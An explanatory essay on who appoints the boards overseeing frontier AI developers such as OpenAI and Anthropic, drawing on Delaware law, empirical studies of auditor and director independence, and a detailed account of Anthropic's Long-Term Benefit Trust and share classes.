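# Who appoints the boards that oversee frontier AI developers, and whether their oversight can be believed

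## What boards do and why it matters who appoints them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Like any corporation, each has a board of directors, a small group with legal authority over the whole company. In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, but a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Proposals made in the United States in 2026 would also create a standards body outside the companies, and someone would have to appoint its board too.

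The people who design oversight arrangements think that overseers behave differently depending on who chose them, and that outsiders have better reason to trust some overseers than others. This section describes ordinary companies first because the unusual ones are modifications of them.

### What a board does, and for whom

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages a company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the company's charter (its founding legal document) provides otherwise. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, the board sets and oversees long-term plans, hires and fires the executive officers, and must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow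 them. Some major transactions also need a stockholder vote. Directors normally decide by majority, so a lone dissenter can argue and vote no but can't block a decision.

Stockholders normally elect the directors, and those holding a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. But if the board is staggered, with only some of the seats up for election each year, stockholders need a stated reason to remove a director, such as misconduct or neglect. This rule is known as for-cause removal.

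Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders two main duties: loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company and not for themselves, and care, which means getting properly informed before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, a judge won't second-guess a decision that unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Directors usually breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. A board that approved a harmful AI model after reading the safety report with reasonable attention would probably not be liable to its stockholders.

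Stockholders discipline directors mainly by electing and removing them. Anthropic made roughly this point when it introduced its trust, noting that stockholders hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. These rights and this form of pay each push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests, whatever the law permits in theory. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes directors as agents for the stockholders, which is roughly accurate as a description of their incentives.

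### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than profit. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider employees or the public only so far as this helps stockholders financially. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

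The sale of Twitter in 2022 illustrates the difference. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley interviewed by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, imagines that Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum. Even then, refusing Musk's offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a benefit corporation could also have considered the effect on the forum.

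A court first ruled on this kind of case in July 2026. MPower Financing, a benefit corporation that finances international students, had taken a rescue loan. The lenders could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round. Converting would have raised their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors hadn't searched hard enough for a better deal. In an ordinary company, the court would have examined whether the directors ran a process reasonably designed to get the best price (the *Revlon* standard). The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this standard can't govern directors who have a legal duty to balance several interests, and it dismissed the suit.

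The law firm Wachtell Lipton concludes in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors of these corporations "can and must" balance the public benefit with other interests. Their power to do so now looks solid, but the duty is less certain. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), MPower's directors won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to weigh the public benefit, so no one had to show that the directors had weighed it.

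The statute itself is fairly weak on enforcement:

- Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. An informed, disinterested decision passes unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.
- Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, 2% of Anthropic would cost about $30 billion, so the $2 million figure is the one that counts. A charity could afford that. It would still have to get past the protection for informed decisions.
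- The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, and against standards that the board picks.

Benefit status has also become easier to drop, because in 2020 Delaware abolished the supermajority stockholder vote required to adopt or give it up. The law lets well-meaning directors act on the public's behalf, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic said it added a trust because of this gap.

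### Where an outsider can appoint

External appointment means that a body other than the company's managers, founders or ordinary shareholders fills board seats. The seats can be on the company's own board, in a trust or foundation above it, or in a body entirely outside the company.

A company can let an outsider appoint directors to its board simply by issuing it a special share that carries that right. The Delaware Code lets a charter give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only those holders can then remove them without cause. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others. Directors elected this way owe the same duties as the rest of the board, to the corporation and its stockholders, including the duty to balance wider interests if it is a benefit corporation. But the outsider, rather than the other stockholders, can choose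 not to keep them, which may matter more in practice than the wording of their duties.

A trust or foundation above the company acts mainly through its choice of directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's trust can't fire the chief executive directly, but can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust can't make everyday decisions, and that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go to the trouble of removing directors. Removing directors is a slow way to stop a product launch. Because the trust chooses directors, it also matters who picks the trustees. They may pick each other, which would make the trust self-perpetuating.

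An outside body, such as a government agency or an industry standards authority, can bind several companies at once. Its members owe nothing to any one company's stockholders, but they depend on what the companies are required to show them, and the industry may help choose them. The columnist Michael Hiltzik has dismissed the regulatory system proposed by the big AI firms as amounting to self-regulation, a charge repeated alongside the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

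### The problem outsiders face

The case for board oversight starts from a conflict of interest, since the people who decide whether to release a powerful model usually gain from its release. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who include its chief executive and president, each hold roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive, though the money promised to charity also grows with the share price. Under OpenAI's safety framework, internal advisers assess the risks, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Benefit corporation law doesn't remove the conflict. Directors must balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit, but under the Delaware Code,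 owning stock does not by itself disqualify them from doing so unless it would count as a conflict in an ordinary company too.

Such people may still decide well. For most everyday choices, safety and profit may well favor the same decision, as Anthropic argues. The trouble comes when they conflict. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract with it and would bear much of the harm if a dangerous model got out.

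Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence, such as test results, near misses and arguments among staff. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at Loyola and UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Gadinis expects a stock market listing to help, since investors ask questions and companies want their trust. That seems plausible for finances but less certain for safety tests, which a company may have good security reasons to keep private.

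An externally appointed overseer is supposed to fix both halves of this: someone who sees the evidence and doesn't profit from the release.

### Independence and credibility

An overseer's independence and credibility are easily confused. Independence is the ability and willingness to decide against the interests of those one oversees, or of those who made the appointment. An overseer is captured if they lack independence because they serve the company, or another interested party, instead of their mandate. Credibility is the reason outsiders have to believe that the overseer is independent and that their decisions will hold. Decisions do not always hold. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later.

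An example with invented numbers shows why credibility matters separately. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and an independent reviewer blocks 80% of unsafe models and mistakenly blocks 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, the reviewer would on average approve 2 of the 10 unsafe ones and 81 of the 90 safe ones, so the chance that an approved model is unsafe is 2 in 83, or about 2.4%.

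A captured reviewer, in this illustration, approves everything. The approval carries no information and the risk is still 10%.

Now suppose outsiders can't tell which kind of reviewer they have and think capture is as likely as not. If each kind reviews 100 models, together they approve 183, of which 12 are unsafe, so an approved model has about a 6.6% chance of being unsafe. This is slightly above the midpoint of 2.4% and 10% because a captured reviewer approves more models, which makes approval itself weak evidence of capture. In general, if outsiders put the chance of capture at *c*, the risk after approval is (0.02 + 0.08*c*) / (0.83 + 0.17*c*).

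| Outsiders' estimate of the chance of capture | Risk after approval |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 10% |

An honest review lowers the risk from a release by 7.6 percentage points, from 10% to 2.4%. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the reviewer is captured, they can count on a reduction of only 3.4 points, even if the reviewer did the job perfectly. Someone willing to accept a release at no more than 5% risk would need to put the chance of capture below about 30%. Doubt about the appointment therefore removes much of an honest review's value to outsiders. Misplaced trust is worse, because outsiders then mistake a 10% risk for a 2.4% one.

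Refusals are more informative than approvals. In this toy setting, a captured reviewer approves everything, so a single block would prove that the reviewer is independent. A real captured overseer could refuse something unimportant to the developer for show, so a real refusal would be weaker evidence. Of the 17 models the honest reviewer blocks, 9 are safe. This gives the developer a respectable-sounding reason to want a gentler reviewer, and it might get one if it has a say in the appointment.

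### Overseers who answer to nobody

A serious objection is that stockholders can remove the directors they elect, whereas trustees who choose their own successors and whom nobody can dismiss may be free of everyone's influence, not only the company's. They could be lazy, wrong about the technology, or committed to a view of AI that few people share, and no voter or investor could do much about it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

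The Los Angeles Times column makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's founders, saying that public shareholders have no voice and must trust the founders' good intentions. This is slightly overstated, because each publicly sold share carries a vote. But the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the total vote on general matters, so the other shareholders can't outvote it. The complaint would still have force if trustees held that power instead of the founders.

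One reply is that an overseer can be independent of the company and still give public reasons, serve a limited term and face dismissal for misconduct. This is fair, but anyone who can dismiss a trustee for negligence could also use the threat of dismissal to pressure a diligent one, so a lot depends on who holds that power and how hard it is to use.

### The choices inside an appointment

The appointing authority is the person or body with the legal power to fill a seat. Naming it settles less than one might expect, because the people who write the rules also have to choose:

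- Who nominates. Whoever draws up the shortlist can decide most of the outcome before anyone votes. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic is using that exemption, as KSL reports.
- Who consents. Under joint appointment, two or more authorities share the choice of a board. They may have split seats, where each fills its own share alone, or shared consent, where the same seat needs the agreement of more than one.
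- How long a term lasts. Large US companies have mostly moved to electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. For an overseer who is supposed to resist pressure, that may be the wrong direction.
- Whether a member can serve again. Hope of reappointment is a reason to please whoever grants it.
- Who can remove a member, and whether they need a cause.
- Who sets the pay, and in what form. Delaware boards fix their own by default. Pay in company shares gives an overseer a stake in the decisions under review.
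- What powers come with the seat. A member who can block a release is in a different position from one who can only advise. An honest reviewer without access to the test data might approve nearly everything, and from outside would look just like a captured one.
- Who holds an override, meaning a lawful way to cancel an overseer's decision, change its powers or abolish it. In the original design of Anthropic's trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

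## What studies show about appointment and independence

There are too few frontier AI developers to compare their boards statistically, so the evidence on appointment comes from factories, ordinary companies and central banks. Whoever appoints an overseer could influence the oversight by picking someone who already agrees with them (selection) and by later rewarding or dropping that person (retention). A fixed term with no reappointment would address much of the retention problem but not selection, so it helps to know which effect a study found.

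### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest test comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, a firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports, but the plant still chose and paid the firm. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

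Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this. Their sample was 473 plants. They picked about half at random and changed four things for those plants over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool and not from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work.
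- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the colleges also re-measured a sample of those plants, which showed how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

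Auditors often underreported pollution. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, they reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80%.

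These figures also suggest that the regulator could rely more on a "compliant" reading under the new system. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, about 34% of the "compliant" readings were false under the old system (28.8 out of every 84.5), compared with about 8% under the new one (5.4 out of 66.9).

Most of the effect seems to come from incentives, not from more honest auditors signing up for the new scheme. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme than at plants outside it.

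Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator was more likely to act on honest reports about them. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it took one of these steps more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

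The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to who appoints the auditors, because the researchers tested the four changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers didn't randomize its timing. Auditors hired by the plants also became more accurate after a recent re-measurement, so checking seems to help even when the plant chooses the auditor. No comparable result isolates the effect of assigning auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because checks are a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still wins business, and assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Taking the choice of auditor away from the plant probably helped, but it was probably not enough by itself.

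The experiment lasted two years, and the people doing the checks might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. It also assigned auditors by lottery, so it shows what can happen when the overseen party loses its choice of auditor, but not whether a government or a foundation would choose well.

### Chief executives and the directors who join them

Nobody assigns company directors by lottery, so the evidence on boards is weaker. It mostly consists of correlations.

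Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, compared companies by whether the chief executive helped choose directors. When the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or there was no such committee, companies appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest. The stock market also reacted less favorably to new independent directors when the chief executive had been involved, so investors seem to have valued these directors less even though they counted as independent. Investors may instead have been reacting to the company, since a chief executive who picks directors may dominate it in other ways. Directors appointed with the chief executive's involvement also more often sat on many other boards, which leaves less time for each.

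After the Enron scandal, US rules took the formal choice of directors away from managers. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, requires a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, as Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) note in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*. But *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that the number of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office, has risen in US firms since Congress tightened governance law in 2002.

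Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, introduced co-option as a measure: the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Suppose a board of ten has eight independent directors, and six of the ten, including five of the independents, joined after the chief executive. The board is 80% independent by the usual count and 60% co-opted, but only 30% of its members are independent and were there before the chief executive. As co-option rises, chief executives become less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, their pay rises without a matching increase in its link to performance, and the company invests more. Hasan and Miah (2024), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, quote Coles and his co-authors as saying that co-option would beat ordinary independence in a "statistical horse race".

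I'd be more certain of this if co-option didn't build up automatically.

Chief executives who do well tend to stay, and the longer they stay, the more directors join after them. The measure also counts directors the chief executive never wanted.

Co-option may have benefits too. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports more innovation at companies with co-opted boards, apparently because executives worry less that a risky project's failure will hurt their careers. *External Networking* points out that connected directors may also learn more, since a powerful chief executive may be reluctant to share private information with independent ones. But *Board co-option and financial statement readability* lists studies that link co-option to misconduct, stock price crashes and greater risk-taking. Stockholders might reasonably accept more risk in exchange for more innovation, but that trade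 is probably a bad one for people who want a board to stop a dangerous release.

*Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2008) separates selection from retention better than the evidence above, because it looks at directors' views before they joined the board, when they had no seat to protect. It followed stock analysts who became directors of companies they had previously covered. Of the recommendations these analysts had made, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% for other analysts. They were also relatively poor analysts, so the companies were apparently not just hiring the people who had judged them most accurately. After the appointments, the companies managed their reported earnings more and performed poorly.

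Cohen and colleagues stress that such directors can meet the regulatory definitions of independence and still be overly sympathetic to management. Management has no need to threaten directors who already agree with it. Some of the analysts may instead have favored management because they hoped for a board seat. Analysts are also a small and unusual group of directors, so the size of the gap may differ among other directors.

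### Worker-elected directors in Germany

Sympathetic directors may weaken a board, and Germany offers a good test of whether adding a few directors chosen by someone else strengthens it. German law used to give workers' representatives a third of the board seats at stock corporations. A reform abolished this requirement for corporations formed after August 1994 but kept it for older ones, so companies founded just before and just after the cutoff had permanently different boards.

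*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies on either side of the cutoff. It used limited liability companies, whose rules didn't change, as a further check. The wage data came from administrative records covering all of German social security, according to NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*.

Jäger and colleagues found no effect of worker directors on wages or the wage structure, and workers' share of the company's income didn't rise. Capital formation, if anything, went up, although some economists had predicted that worker directors would discourage investment. An earlier version of the study also reported less outsourcing and no clear effect on profitability.

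One would expect worker directors to fight for wages above all. A simple explanation for the null result is that they hold only a third of the votes, so the other directors can outvote them. Another possible explanation is that German unions and employers often settle wages outside the company, leaving the board little to decide, but Jäger and colleagues found no larger effects in industries where few such agreements apply.

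This result is fairly discouraging for the hope that a minority of directors chosen by outsiders can redirect a company by voting. It also counts against the fear that such directors would ruin the company. Investment rose and outsourcing fell, which suggests that a minority may still have influence through discussion or information, although the study doesn't show how. The study also doesn't test a minority with a veto, which could matter much more.

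### Central banks and the gap between law and practice

Economists have studied appointment rules closely at central banks, because governments often want lower interest rates than a central bank should give them. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank laws in up to 72 countries. Four of their items concern the governor:

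| Item | Score of 1 | An intermediate score | Score of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints | The bank's own board | The legislature (0.5) | One or two members of the government |
| Length of term | Over eight years | Five years (0.5) | Under four years, or as the appointer wishes |
| Dismissal | No provision for it | Only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) | The government can dismiss unconditionally |
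| Other government posts | The law forbids them | With the government's permission (0.5) | No rule against them |

The average of these four items makes up 20% of the index, so the appointing authority alone counts for 5%. Limits on lending to the government count for half. The top appointment score goes to a bank whose own board picks the governor, an arrangement close to a self-perpetuating body. This makes sense if the government is the only threat to the bank's independence. An index of this kind wouldn't measure whether a central bank had become too close to commercial banks.

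The score measures legal independence, which is what the written rules provide. Actual independence is how overseers behave when someone powerful wants a different decision. Cukierman and his co-authors found that more legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better guide. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years, but by custom they offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

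Turnover can also be a misleading measure of independence, because a governor who always obliges the government may keep the job for decades. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One*, therefore looked at political ties, and linked higher inflation to early departures in which an ally of the government took over. In all these studies, causation may partly run the other way, since high inflation can lead to a governor's removal. A public that hates inflation may also demand both a strict law and low inflation.

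An overseer can be more or less independent in practice than the law provides. A rule that allows removal only for cause doesn't stop anyone from asking for a resignation. A government can obey every appointment rule and still pick a friend, and it may be able to change the law if a central bank resists. An overseer with weak legal protection may still act independently because dismissal would cause a scandal. Written rules are therefore evidence about independence, but outsiders also need to know what has happened when someone tested them.

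### Directors whom a controlling shareholder can remove

Company law has a similar gap. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to elect the whole board, but courts and regulators often rely on independent directors to protect the other investors from that shareholder, for instance when the shareholder wants to sell something to the company. "Independent" here means having no ties to the company or the controlling shareholder apart from the board seat.

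Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that holding a board seat ties a director to the controlling shareholder. The controller chose the director, can decline to renominate them and can usually remove them, while other investors can do none of these things. This can influence a director without any threat, although Dole Food's controller did threaten a director who opposed a deal. Directors may also feel grateful to the controller for their seats. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that many directors have integrity and take their duties seriously, but they point out that company law doesn't rely on integrity alone anywhere else.

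Delaware's courts have been inconsistent about whether to trust directors' independence from a controlling shareholder. When a controller buys out the other investors, judges won't simply defer to a committee of independent directors, but in other cases they have often deferred. In a 2004 case involving Martha Stewart's company, the court held that her 94% of the votes was not enough to cast reasonable doubt on a director's independence.

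The proposed remedy is a small number of "enhanced-independence" directors who answer at least partly to the other investors. Appointment, reelection and dismissal are separate decisions, and for each one the law can give the power to the controller, require both sides to agree, or give it to the other investors. That makes 27 possible combinations. Several real systems have tried some of them:

| Decision | Controller decides | Both must agree | Other investors decide |
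| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First appointment | US default | UK, Israel | Italy, American Stock Exchange |
| Reelection | US default | UK | Israel, American Stock Exchange |
| Dismissal | US default, UK, Italy | Israel | American Stock Exchange |

The American Stock Exchange entry refers to the exchange's 1976 guidelines, which let holders of lower-vote shares elect at least a quarter of the board and lapsed in the mid-1980s. The UK entry refers to rules from 2014, under which the other investors' veto was weaker than it looks. If they disagreed with the controller, the company could hold a second vote 90 to 120 days later that needed only an ordinary majority, so the controller could get past the veto by waiting.

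Bebchuk and Hamdani think a mutual veto is the minimum that would work, and that even this would favor the controller, who knows more about the candidates and has more reason to organize. They make a case for requiring both the controller and the other investors to consent to a director's first appointment, then letting the other investors alone decide on reelection and dismissal. The controller could then screen out unsuitable candidates but not punish a director later. These directors would have a leading role only where the controller's interests conflict with those of other investors, and the controller would still appoint most of the board.

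Strampelli, in *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies*, accepts and extends the argument, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) have since built on the same idea. Lin raises the most useful challenge in *Beyond Beholden*. She thinks the usual account pays too much attention to gratitude and fear, and shows that controllers also reward cooperative "independent" directors with senior jobs and board seats at other firms they control. A director who is protected from dismissal may therefore still want to please the controller to get another position. This incentive is greater when the controller has many companies and makes the decisions personally. If Lin is right, protection against dismissal isn't enough, and a rule would also have to restrict what directors can accept from the controller afterwards.

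Another difficulty is that the other investors may not use their power to appoint directors, and that power is of little use if they leave the choice to the people they are supposed to check. Bebchuk and Hamdani themselves cite research showing that institutional investors in Israel didn't vote on directors even when the law let them veto the controller's candidates. In Italy, a 2013 study found that investors put up minority candidates in 40% of elections.

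Directors chosen by a controller may still be useful. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite studies from Korea, India and elsewhere suggesting that adding ordinary independent directors can raise the value of controlled companies. The controller's power over these directors' seats probably reduces their independence without eliminating it.

### What carries over to AI developers

The basic incentives should be much the same in AI oversight. An AI company's managers have the same reasons as a factory owner to prefer a lenient overseer, and an appointee has the same reasons to want another term. The selection problem may even be worse. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the developers, invested in them or hope to do so. An appointing authority that insists on expertise may therefore have to choose among candidates who are rather sympathetic to the developers.

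Enhanced-independence directors, the remedy for controlled companies, are less directly applicable to frontier AI developers. The worry about controllers is relevant at Anthropic, where the founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, even though a trust elects most of the board. But enhanced-independence directors answer to investors, who may want a risky model released as much as the founders do. A director meant to protect the public needs an appointing authority with some reason to care about the public, and none of these studies tests such an authority on a company's board.

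Measurement is a bigger problem, because there are few frontier developers and their boards rarely face a decision in which safety clearly conflicts with profit. The Gujarat study had 473 plants, thousands of readings and legal limits for each pollutant. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly overseen developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a well overseen one has a 0.5% chance. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 4,700 company-years of data for each kind of developer. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 900 years.

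There is also no record of AI catastrophes for scoring boards' past decisions. Smaller incidents are easier to count, but a more honest overseer might report more of them and so look worse, as the honest auditors' plants did on paper. Re-measurement also has a narrower use for AI. A second laboratory can repeat a developer's safety test and catch a false result, but if the test is a poor guide to real danger, both laboratories will get the same misleading answer.

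Some of the researchers' methods still work on a single company. Outsiders can look up what appointees said about a developer before they joined its board, as Cohen and his co-authors did with analysts. They can count the directors who joined after the chief executive did. They can also track how overseers leave, what jobs they take next and who replaces them. These signs are imperfect, since a favorable opinion may be sincere and an overseer may resign for family reasons, but outsiders can collect them before a disaster happens.

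## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The directors in these studies owed their seats to managers, investors, workers or a controlling shareholder. Since 2023, Anthropic has instead had a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect some of its directors, and that number has grown to a majority. For its stock market listing, Anthropic added a new share that gives its seven founders most of the votes on nearly everything else. Two groups therefore choose the board, and it isn't immediately clear which would prevail if they disagreed.

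### How the trust works

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can take them to court if they misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a Delaware "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose and has no such beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Morley, a law professor at Yale, and the other two, partners at a law firm, all helped Anthropic design the trust, so they know it well but aren't neutral.

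The trust holds Class T stock, a special class of Anthropic shares used mainly to elect and remove directors. At first it held a small number of these shares, with a very small financial claim. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a 1-for-1,000 reverse split in September 2026 left the trust with one share. That share has no economic rights and no expiry date.

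The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The company's charter set a deadline for the last step, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, which got the charter from the State of Delaware. The trust would get its majority on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted to be able to correct an untested structure and because it thought young companies work best when few people have to agree.

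The trust has five trustee seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have elected new ones since then. Morley and his co-authors explain that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but their account mentions no duty to follow them. The trustees can also ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

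Trustees serve one year at a time. On the scale that Cukierman and his co-authors used for central bank governors, this design would get the top mark for who appoints and the bottom mark for length of term. Morley and his co-authors defend the short term as a way to make trustees reassess each other often. But a trustee who annoys the others could also be out within a year, and the others must hear the chief executive's opinion before choosing a replacement. This puts some pressure on trustees, though less than if the company could dismiss them.

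### The trustees and directors so far

The trust started slowly. Of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, left in April 2024. Later in 2024, AI Lab Watch complained that the trust had replaced neither of them and had also left a board seat unfilled. Sitting trustees choose new ones, so the trust shrinks if they don't replace those who leave.

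The move to a board majority may have been slow too. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post found reports that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board had declared the $6 billion milestone met then, the trust could have elected a majority by about July 2025, but it did not do so until April 2026. The charter may count funds differently from the press, and April 2026 was still a year ahead of the final deadline. But the waiting period began only when the board determined that the milestone had been met, so the directors had some control over when they would lose their majority.

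Kingston, a business ethics professor who has pieced together the board's history from company announcements, gives most of the dates below.

| Director | Joined | Who chose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Founder | Other stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Founder | Other stockholders, though possibly the trust by April 2026 |
| Yasmin Razavi | Before the trust's majority | Other stockholders |
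| Jay Kreps, software executive | 2024; left 22 May 2026 | The trust |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | 13 February 2026 | Probably the trust, but Anthropic didn't say so at the time |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | 14 April 2026 | The trust |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. That required four of the seven directors, but only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan had clearly been chosen by the trust. Kingston first took Liddell to be the fourth, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. It would be odd, and rather important, if the trust had given one of its seats to a founder who runs the company. Liddell seems the simpler explanation, because Kingston later counted Daniela Amodei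 among the directors elected by stockholders.

The majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down in May, leaving six directors, of whom the trust had chosen three.

The trustees have changed even more than the directors. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee by October. In mid-2026 Kingston counted three trustees: Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June according to Lichtenberg. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could have exercised the trust's power over the board at that point.

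Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the trust on 21 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trust then had four trustees, and one seat was still empty when Anthropic published its prospectus five days later.

### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of stock that separate voting power from financial interest to an unusual degree.

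| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
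| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Stockholders decide most matters by the general vote, including the election of every director except the Class T directors. The founders also own Class A shares, and Financial Express puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. Adding seven such holdings to the 50.1% gives the founders about 61% of the general vote together.

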